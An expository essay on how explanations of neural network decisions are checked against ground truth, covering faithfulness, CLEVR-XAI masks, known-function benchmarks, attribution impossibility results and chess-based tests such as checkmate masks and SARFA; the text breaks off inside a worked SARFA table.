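# Ground truth for evaluating explanations of neural network decisions

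## What it means to check an explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the program's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. The trained network then uses arithmetic to turn any input into an output. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and computes a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's decision. A chess network's decision is a move, and a language model's is a piece of text.

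Anyone who has a neural network's weights can repeat its arithmetic and reach the same decision, but a doctor cannot learn from a few hundred million multiplications why the network classified a scan as malignant. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that produce shorter, more readable explanations. These explanations can sound right and still be wrong, so checking one requires a *reference point*, a fact or measurement that does not come from the explanation itself. Researchers call a reference point *ground truth* when they treat it as the correct answer. A good deal of confusion in this field arises because they do not specify what the ground truth is about.

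### Three kinds of explanation

An *attribution map* gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. For photographs, it is usually a heat map over the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the simplest method, which calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the chosen label's score, then draws the pixels with the largest effects brightest.

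A verbal account gives the reason for a decision in sentences. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a language model called QUEEN to write such accounts of chess moves. In one endgame, QUEEN recommended promoting a pawn to a queen with check. It added that White's best reply was to capture the new queen, after which Black's king would take a rook.

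Other explanations use *concepts*, which are properties that people can name and that help to explain many decisions. "Work experience" is a concept for a network that sorts job applications. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) lists chess concepts such as "opponent pieces tied to passive defence", and specifies which pieces count, including those that must guard an attacked pawn or are the only guard of another attacked piece. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation local if it concerns a concept's influence on a single prediction, and global if it concerns the influence across all the data.

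Some explanations also refer to what happens inside the network, which computes in stages called layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to detect a concept from those numbers, such as the presence of a passed pawn in a chess position (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to promotion).

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see how the output changes. A *counterfactual* is a changed input and what the network does with it, or a changed choice and what follows from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example with Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an analysis of its activations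 suggested that it had represented "Texas" on the way. Researchers then replaced the internal pattern for Texas with one for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had reached "Austin" by a route that bypassed Texas, the swap should not have had this effect.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the network's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If developers train a text generator on explanations written by people, it will learn to write explanations that people like, but that training doesn't check them against the network whose decisions they are supposed to explain.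 Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program made its forecast.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation cannot establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show what the system had relied on.

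Real attribution methods have come close to this. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels, so that it could do no better than guess on new digits. Most of the attribution methods they tried still produced a picture of a recognisable digit, much like the one they produced for a properly trained network. These pictures looked like explanations even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. Only two methods fully passed the team's checks. Later work softened this verdict somewhat, because a method that fails with one combination of network and task is not necessarily insensitive to the weights in general.

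Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure how faithful a method is, for which networks and on which inputs, because they do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where the omission matters.

### The truth about the task and the truth about the network

If people's opinions will not do, we can compare the explanation with the truth, which could mean either of two things. The *truth about the task* is what should decide the network's answer. If the question is whether a photograph contains a sheep, that is the sheep. The *truth about the network* is what did decide its answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws the same distinction and holds that an explanation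 should describe the features that influenced the prediction, even when the network relied on an accidental correlation.

Neural networks do learn shortcuts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained to learn one. A red patch marked sheep in the training photographs, and the network came to rely on it. When later tested on sheep without the patch, the network often labelled them cows.

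Now take a photograph of a sheep with a red patch in one corner, and two networks that both label it "sheep". One relies on the animal, the other on the patch. An experimenter can tell them apart by painting over a region and watching the score for "sheep". In the notation of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the importance of a region *S* is

*g* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* \ *S*),

where *f*(*x*) is the network's score for the original picture and *f*(*x* \ *S*) its score once the region is gone. Suppose the patch-reliant network gives "sheep" a score of 0.95 for the whole photograph, 0.93 with the animal painted out and 0.20 with the patch painted out. Then the animal's importance is 0.02 and the patch's is 0.75.

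An attribution map for either network might highlight the animal or the patch, which makes four cases. The last column compares the map with the truth about the task, based on how much of the highlighting falls inside the sheep's outline.

| The network relied on | The map highlights | Faithful? | Score against the sheep's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sheep | the sheep | yes | high |
| the sheep | the patch | no | low |
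| the patch | the patch | yes | low |
| the patch | the sheep | no | high |

When the network relies on the sheep, scoring against the outline judges both maps correctly. When the network relies on the patch, both scores are wrong, because the map that exposes the shortcut scores low and the map that hides it scores high. As the table shows, this happens because the score depends only on what the map highlights and can be computed without the network. A program that finds animals in photographs would earn full marks for both networks without access to either.

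This is worse than an occasional error, because networks with hidden shortcuts are the ones that most need explaining. It is also why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers supplied by people to evaluate faithfulness, since those answers reflect people's beliefs about what the network should have done.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, made the objection for graph networks, whose inputs are points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a common test at the time, researchers planted a small pattern, such as five points in the shape of a house, in a random graph. The pattern determined the correct label, and an explanation scored well if it identified the pattern. Chaszczewicz describes the problems Faber and colleagues found with this test. Suppose pattern A calls for one label and pattern B for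 another. A network can give A's label by default and change its answer only when it detects B. Pattern A then plays no part in its decisions, and an explanation that fails to find A is correct. The network may also need only part of the house to recognise it, in which case a faithful explanation will show only that part. A badly trained network may not have learned the pattern at all. In some datasets, a trivial rule such as "highlight the nearest neighbours" finds the planted pattern without using the network.

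Disagreement between the two standards may not be limited to corner cases. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applied both standards to the same attributions. When compared with the known features, the explanations for one class scored better in seven of eight datasets. When the input was disturbed and the damage to the prediction measured, the explanations for the other class scored better in six of the eight.

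### Where reference points come from

For an ordinary network on ordinary data, nobody has a list of the true reasons for its decisions. Researchers have instead obtained reference points for checking explanations by construction, from the rules of a game, and by measuring interventions.

Construction means making the data, or the network, so that the relevant facts are known in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background has no connection with the label, so a network that has learned the task should have little use for it. In a real photograph of a bird, by contrast, the network may have used the sky. The outline of the constructed shape is a fact about the task, and there is some reason to think it also shows what the network used, although one corner might be enough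 to identify a triangle. Faber and colleagues also kept the comparison with planted patterns, and designed three new datasets to avoid the faults they had listed. No explanation method did well on all three.

Building the network as well gets closer to the truth about it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a very simple model that can be its own reference point. It multiplies its first input by 0.7 and its second by 0.3 and adds the results, so the multipliers are the importances. Several standard metrics would still score an explanation the same if the multipliers were 0.51 and 0.49. For larger models, *Pando* (2026) generates a random decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no tests on up to four of ten fields, and trains a language model to give the same answers as the tree. The tree then shows which fields decide the answer.

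Games provide another kind of fact to check explanations against. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and what counts as a win, and a program called a *chess engine* can work out much of what follows from a move. It explores a *search tree* of moves and replies, evaluates the positions it reaches, and assigns a value to each branch. It reports the advantage in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, and a *principal variation*, the line of best moves it found for both sides. Bhaskar and colleagues consider modern engines reliable enough, with sufficient search, for people to treat these outputs as an oracle.

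We can use a chess engine's analysis to check claims about a position, but not claims about how a neural network judged it. A *policy network* gives a probability for each legal move in a position, without searching. A *value network* estimates the chances of winning from a position. Either network may be right because of a surface pattern that happens to fit, and the engine's analysis would be the same if the network were right for another reason.

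Interventions provide evidence about the network itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that the true causes of a language model's behaviour are usually unknown. They edit the prompt, resample the model's responses and record how often the behaviour still occurs. They treat these measurements as ground truth, but not the written explanations the investigations produce, however compelling.

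Measuring the effect of deleting part of an input can also mislead. Faber and colleagues describe a label that applies when a graph contains pattern A or pattern B. If both are present, deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant although the network uses both. Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, and the hole itself may cause the change in the network's output.

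### Partial reference points

Most reference points are *partial*, meaning they test only some of the claims in an explanation. QUEEN's account of the pawn promotion, for example, gives the recommended move, White's best reply, and an advantage for Black of about 5.22 pawns (522 centipawns), all of which an engine can check. The account also calls the new queen Black's most dangerous piece, which no search can settle until somebody defines "dangerous". A reader will naturally take the account to mean that these considerations led the network to its move, but the search tree provides no evidence about that.

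Reference points about the network are also incomplete. The decision trees in *Pando* specify which fields determine the answer, but the paper does not claim that the trained models store anything like a tree. Karvonen and colleagues likewise limit their claims to behaviour. Their edits can show that a phrase in the prompt changed the answer, but not what the model computed in between.

Explanations are harder to check when they cite concepts. An experimenter can paint over a red patch in a photograph without changing the rest, but removing "pieces tied to passive defence" from a chess position means moving or deleting pieces. That also changes the threats, perhaps the material and quite possibly the best move. The network's new output is a response to all of these changes together.

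## Images built so that the relevant objects are known: CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR-XAI is a benchmark for attribution maps. It consists of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, questions about them, and a mask for each question that marks the pixels of the objects needed to answer it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) builds the benchmark with the generator behind CLEVR, an older dataset for testing whether networks can reason about scenes. The same picture can appear with different questions, so an attribution map has to highlight different objects depending on the question, whereas a photograph classifier usually has one object to find.

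### From a question to a mask

The generator lists the objects in a scene, with their size, colour, material, shape and position, and renders the picture from the list. Each question comes with a short program that works out the answer from the same list. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program keeps the tiny objects, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that one object remains and looks up its material. The pixels of that object become the mask.

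The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, each with three to ten objects. Its 39,761 simple questions each ask about a single object. Arras and colleagues made two masks for each question, one covering the target object and one covering every object in the scene. The second mask only tests whether a heatmap highlights objects rather than the background.

Another 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparing objects or following spatial relations, and it is less clear which objects matter for these. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, finds a small brown sphere among them, and then selects everything else of the sphere's size. The narrowest mask contains only objects that the program had to identify uniquely, here the sphere. A second mask adds the last set of objects the program selected, a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube. A third includes every set selected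 at any step, so it also contains a large purple cylinder, which is shiny but not the sphere's size. Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to choose among the masks, and they report results for all three.

### Two scores

Let *M* be the set of pixels in the mask, *R*ₖ the relevance that a map gives to pixel *k*, and *N* the number of pixels in the picture. The *relevance mass accuracy* is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask:

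mass accuracy = Σ*ₖ*∈*M* *R*ₖ / Σ*ₖ*₌₁*ᴺ* *R*ₖ.

For the *relevance rank accuracy*, let *K* be the number of pixels in the mask, and take the *K* pixels with the highest relevance. The score is the fraction of them that lie inside:

rank accuracy = |top *K* pixels ∩ *M*| / *K*.

Here is a map for a picture of sixteen pixels, with the four pixels of the target object in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
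|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **6** | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | **4** | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The relevance totals 20, with 16 inside the mask, so the mass accuracy is 0.80. The four highest values are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Three of these are inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. If the 3 outside the mask were 23 instead, the mass accuracy would fall to 16/40, or 0.40, while the rank accuracy would stay at 0.75.

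Both scores depend on the size of the target. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a mass accuracy equal to the share of the picture that the mask covers, so a map can score higher by chance when the objects are large.

### How eleven methods scored

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions, taking the question into account. It correctly answered 93.3% of the CLEVR test questions and 98.2% of the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI. They scored attribution maps only for correct answers, to keep failed predictions from adding noise. They also excluded complex questions that involve counting, because the network was weaker on them, and complex questions that ask whether an object exists when the answer is no, because the image then has no such object for the map to highlight.

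Several of the methods build on the plain gradient, the effect of a tiny change to each pixel on the output score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes its variance over such copies. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference picture, called a *baseline*, to the real picture, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons according to their contributions. Excitation Backprop is a variant of LRP. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet change the rule for passing gradients backwards. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

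These are the mean scores on the simple questions. The last column covers only targets of at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on any object | Mass on large target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
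| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

On the complex questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the narrowest of the three question-dependent masks and 0.91 with the widest. The increase is partly arithmetic, because the masks are nested, so a larger mask can't contain less of the same map.

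LRP ranked first, and Samek helped develop it, according to BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*. However, Arras and colleagues gave every method the same advantage by running it with the settings that scored best on the benchmark itself. A user with a real network has no mask to tune against, and the choice of settings mattered a great deal. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend.

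Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline and 0.27 with the black one its developers used. Much of this gap arises because the formula multiplies by the difference between the picture and the baseline, which is close to zero where a grey floor meets a grey baseline. The floor then gets almost no relevance, regardless of how the network used it. Some of the method's 0.97 in the "any object" column must come from this match in colour.

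Grad-CAM's low score is also hard to interpret, since a coarse map can highlight the right object and still extend far beyond its edges. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target was large. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very small shapes in its *Where's Waldo?* benchmark because blurry maps do badly on them.

This ranking nearly reverses an earlier one. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM were the two methods that passed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that tests on altered networks are too far removed from the prediction under study. But both results can be right, because a method might outline objects well and still be largely insensitive to the network. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a randomisation test alongside its localisation scores.

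### Whether the mask shows what the network used

The mask shows which objects matter for the task, but the benchmark is valid only if the network relies on those objects too. In BIFOLD's account of the work, Samek argues that it does because "we know exactly what the model has to look at". The floor is the same in every picture, so it carries no information about the answer. The objects are also crowded and overlap, which makes it hard for a network to judge a shape from the empty space around it.

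Arras and colleagues tested the assumption with questions about colour, because an object's colour can be determined only from the object itself. If the network often relied on other parts of the image for other kinds of question, the maps should fit the mask better on colour questions. The scores hardly changed, with LRP going from 0.85 to 0.87 and Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.70. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the target object whatever the question.

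I doubt that the colour test is enough to validate the mask, because the test relies on the same attribution maps that the mask is meant to evaluate. Scores would also stay level if a method tended to highlight the named object regardless of how the network reached its answer. And to report the tiny sphere's colour, a network must first find the sphere, which may involve comparing its size with that of its neighbours.

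The network may use the floor even if the floor carries no information about the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but can still improve a prediction. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. The second reading contains no information about the signal, but a model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second reading from the first. The article criticises SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and other popular methods for giving importance to such variables. But giving importance to the second reading describes the model correctly, because the model does use it. CLEVR's lighting varies from picture to picture, so a network could use the brightness of the floor to correct an object's apparent colour. Arras and colleagues also mention shadows,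 which lie outside the mask and might help with questions about shape.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that networks trained on CLEVR depend on more than the question requires. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained a program to rearrange the objects in a scene so that a network would change its answer. They reran the question's program on each new scene and rejected the scene if the correct answer had changed. They also kept the objects within the boundaries of ordinary CLEVR scenes. They tested seven networks, including a Relation Network with 93.2% accuracy, and report that CLEVR models were easy to fool. This weakens the claim that a correct answer shows the network attended to the right object for the right reason. It doesn't show which pixels mattered, because the trained program could move the target as well as its neighbours.

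The assumption is much weaker when researchers apply the score to real images. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used mass accuracy on brain scans in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one network normally and another with an added objective that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The added objective raised mass accuracy from 11.17% to 18.01%. But when they deleted or restored pixels in order of relevance, one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so there was never much reason to assume that the network's evidence lay inside the outline.

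### Benchmarks with a known function

A more direct check on CLEVR-XAI would be to render the scene again without one object and measure how much the network's answer changes. The FunnyBirds benchmark (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. Its training pictures include birds with parts missing, so a bird without a beak still resembles the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series traced from the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers.

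In the tables they know the function that produces the labels. Each row has three features between 0 and 1, in steps of one hundredth, and the label is "yes" when

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6.

They trained a network on these labels until it reproduced them almost perfectly. A feature's true importance is again the change in the network's output after an intervention. Here the intervention lowers the feature by one step, which always keeps it within the range of the training data.

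The similarity score is 1 when a method's distribution of importance matches the true one. On the tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, a rule-based method called LORE 0.78, Integrated Gradients 0.64 and LIME 0.56. The best scores on the other data were much lower, at 0.38 on the silhouettes and 0.52 on the time series. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, scored 0.007 on the time series.

The gradient's 0.98 is unsurprising, because the gradient is almost the same quantity as the benchmark's truth. A gradient is the effect of an infinitely small change, and the benchmark's truth is the effect of a change of one hundredth. We can see how much the size of the change matters by computing each feature's share of the importance in two ways, using the sum on the left of the formula at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.5 and *x*₃ = 0.5.

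| Feature | Lower it by one step | Set it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1% | 65% |
| *x*₂ | 66% | 23% |
| *x*₃ | 33% | 12% |

The first feature contributes the most to the sum, but at *x*₁ = 1 its sine curve is flat, so a small change has almost no effect. For this sum, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give exactly the right-hand column, so it would be perfect by one definition of true importance and badly wrong by the other.

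Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, takes the truth from the function behind the labels instead of from the trained network. His tasks have twenty features, of which only five or six matter. In one of them the label is the largest of three scores, *x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅ and *x*₀*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₄, after some random noise. The true importance of feature *j* is

|(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) · ∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ|,

scaled so that the features add up to 1, where *s* is the score for the class and *x̄*ⱼ is the feature's average in the training data. Katakam's own method had the highest rank correlation with this truth in all three of his tasks. In the task above it reached 0.53, against 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. His method multiplies the same distance from the average by a filtered version of the network's gradient, so it has the form of the answer built in.

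Katakam's ground truth also doesn't establish which features the network learned to use. He excludes wrong answers because the network may have reached them through other features, but it may have reached correct answers that way too. His networks fitted every training label, including the ones that noise had made wrong, and then got about 84% to 92% of new cases right. They may well have used the irrelevant features to memorise the noisy labels. In the task above, even his method assigned 40% of its importance to those features, and some of that could be accurate. On two real datasets, he removed the features that each of the five methods ranked highest and retrained the network, but the results were too close for the order of the methods to mean much.

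These choices are a large part of why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that every such method depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent. To remove a person's rent from a loan application, one method might substitute the rent of a random applicant, and another the rents typical of people with the same income. The two methods agree in general only if the features are independent, so they can rank the features differently even when both are computed correctly.

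### What complete attributions cannot reveal

One could accept all this and still hope that, once the baseline is fixed, an attribution tells us something about how the network would respond to a changed input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods there is no such guarantee. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and two properties define it. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the network's output minus its average output on the baseline:

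Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the network's output is a sum of functions of single features, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole output.

Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant by income, scaled so that the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. Model A's score equals the income. Model B's score is 1.5 times the income up to 0.8, and 2 minus the income above that. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the attribution of income is 1 in both cases. If the applicant's income rises to 1.1, model A's score rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.9. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the applicant whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

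The proof generalises this trick to any behaviour near the applicant and any value for the attribution. It changes the function far from the applicant until its average on the baseline makes the subtraction give the chosen value, while leaving the behaviour nearby unchanged. With many features, the model can be made to depend on only one, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case. The construction needs a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to be changed this way, such as neural networks of moderate size. Linear models are not flexible enough, and for them these attributions do show the effect of a change.

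Now imagine a user who must decide from the attribution whether a model has behaviour A or behaviour B near an input. Let *specificity* be the probability of a correct verdict that the user can guarantee for every model with behaviour A, and *sensitivity* the same for B. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss scores exactly 1. The result holds whether the user wants to know if raising a feature would raise the output or if the output depends on the feature at all. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the network ignores a watermark on an X-ray.

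This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on models trained in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover, provably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. With the larger changes used in the experiments, it and other local methods sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

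They propose querying the network directly instead of using attribution. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this guarantee is practical for a watermark but not for every pixel of a photograph.

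## Chess positions in which the decisive pieces are known

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying a network directly, which is unusually easy in chess because the rules completely determine the answers to some questions. A king is in *check* when an enemy piece threatens to capture it, and the position is *checkmate* when no legal move removes the threat. A short program can determine whether either applies to any position. It can also remove a piece and repeat the test to show whether the result depended on that piece.

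Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, turned this into a test for attribution maps. They took games that people played on the website Lichess in May 2021 and that ended in checkmate. They skipped the first ten moves of each game, which many games share, and sampled positions until they had about ten million in each of three classes: no check, check and checkmate. Each position comes with masks that mark the important squares.

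### How the rules produce the masks

For a position without check, the mask covers every square that the enemy pieces control. The king stands on none of them, which proves that it is not in check. For a position with check, the mask covers the squares where legal moves start or end, because a single legal move proves that the position is not checkmate. The mask includes the square of the piece giving check only if the defender can capture that piece.

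For checkmate, the mask covers the pieces essential to the mate. Mücke and Pfahler count a piece as essential if the position would no longer be checkmate without it. These pieces include the attackers, the pieces that protect them, the enemy pieces that guard the king's escape squares, and the king's own pieces that block its escape. In one of their examples, a black queen on h5 mates a white king on h3. A black pawn on f4 guards the escape square g3, and a white pawn occupies g2. If either pawn were removed, the king could escape.

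They call the masks "near" ground truth because a position has several equally valid explanations. The squares that the enemy controls could also explain a check, since the king then stands on one of them. The dataset therefore includes all three kinds of mask for every position so that users can choose. Arras and colleagues had the same difficulty with their complex questions. "Near" refers only to the choice among correct descriptions of the position, not to whether a network relied on the marked squares.

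### What the distances show

Mücke and Pfahler trained a convolutional network to sort positions into the three classes, and it classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions correctly. Its input is twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, with a 1 wherever that piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Mücke and Pfahler ran several attribution methods on the network and kept the largest absolute score for each square.

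One of their measures is the *correlation distance*, which is 1 minus the correlation between map and mask. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 when the two are unrelated. These are the average distances, with a dash where no value was reported.

| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Occlusion | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
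| Integrated Gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.91 | – | 0.40 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | – | – | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

*Feature ablation* sets each input to zero in turn and records how the network's output changes. Occlusion apparently did the same thing here, since its results are identical. For checkmate, feature ablation's distance is 0.0485, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. For positions without check, the distance is about 1.02, so the map has almost no correlation with the mask.

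The success on checkmate is less impressive than it looks, because the checkmate mask favours methods that remove pieces. The mask marks the pieces whose removal ends the mate, and setting a 1 to zero removes a piece. If a network still classifies the altered positions correctly, its checkmate score will fall when a marked piece is removed and stay high otherwise, however the network works internally. This is an inference from the design of the dataset; Mücke and Pfahler did not test it. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for data that vary in space and time, deals with a similar problem by computing a separate ground truth for each way of filling in the hidden parts of an input. It then grades each method against the ground truth that uses the same way of filling them in.

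In the example with the queen on h5, four gradient-based maps highlighted the king and the queen but gave little weight to the pawns on f4 and g2. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods may pick up on a queen near the king, which often goes with checkmate, and miss the subtler rules. It is unclear from the maps alone whether the network ignored the pawns or the methods failed to show their influence. Feature ablation can help separate these explanations because it measures the network's response to removing a pawn. Ablation closely matches the masks, which suggests that the network usually does respond to such pieces and that the gradient-based maps understate their influence.

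A simpler explanation for the failure on positions without check is that many of the squares in that mask are empty. Mücke and Pfahler attribute the failure to the network using other criteria. An empty square is already all zeros, so feature ablation leaves it unchanged and gives it a score of zero. Input × Gradient also gives it zero because it multiplies by the input, and so does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is an empty board. The methods with this limitation are exactly the ones with distances above 1. They could not have matched the mask even if the network had checked every square that the enemy controls.

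Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM came closest to the masks overall, but their conclusion depends on measures that are sensitive to the size of the scores. If a mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), a map of (10, 10, 0, 0) has its high scores on the right squares, but its Euclidean distance from the mask is 12.7. A blank map, with zeros everywhere, has a distance of only 1.4. On positions without check, the first-layer version of Guided Grad-CAM had a Euclidean distance of 5.48, and its largest error on a single square averaged 1.004. A blank map would give almost the same numbers if the mask had about 30 squares, and its correlation would be undefined, which would explain the dash in the table. Mücke and Pfahler dropped cosine distance because it was almost 1 in every case. A value that high is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.95 on checkmates, so the distances need recomputing before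 anyone ranks methods by them.

### Explaining a move: SARFA

A chess player usually wants to know why a program chose a move, which the checkmate masks do not address. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It removes one piece at a time and measures how the values of the available moves change.

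Earlier methods also removed pieces, but they highlighted some that had nothing to do with the move. In one position, the chess engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The earlier methods marked White's queen as important because removing it makes every move worse. They also marked a black pawn on c6 because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

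Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the program's value for move *a* in position *s*, let *â* be the chosen move, and let *s*′ be the position after the removal. SARFA first converts the value of the chosen move into a share of the total:

*P*(*s*, *â*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *â*) / Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The sum includes only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The loss in this share is

Δ*p* = *P*(*s*, *â*) − *P*(*s*′, *â*).

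If a removal lowers the value of every move equally, Δ*p* is zero. To find out whether the removal also rearranged the other moves, SARFA computes their shares without the chosen move, *R*(*a*) before the removal and *R*′(*a*) after it. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are the same:

*D* = Σₐ *R*′(*a*) ln(*R*′(*a*) / *R*(*a*)), and *K* = 1 / (1 + *D*).

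The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*).

Here is an invented position with three moves, where the program chooses A.

| Board | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Δ*p* | *K* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | |
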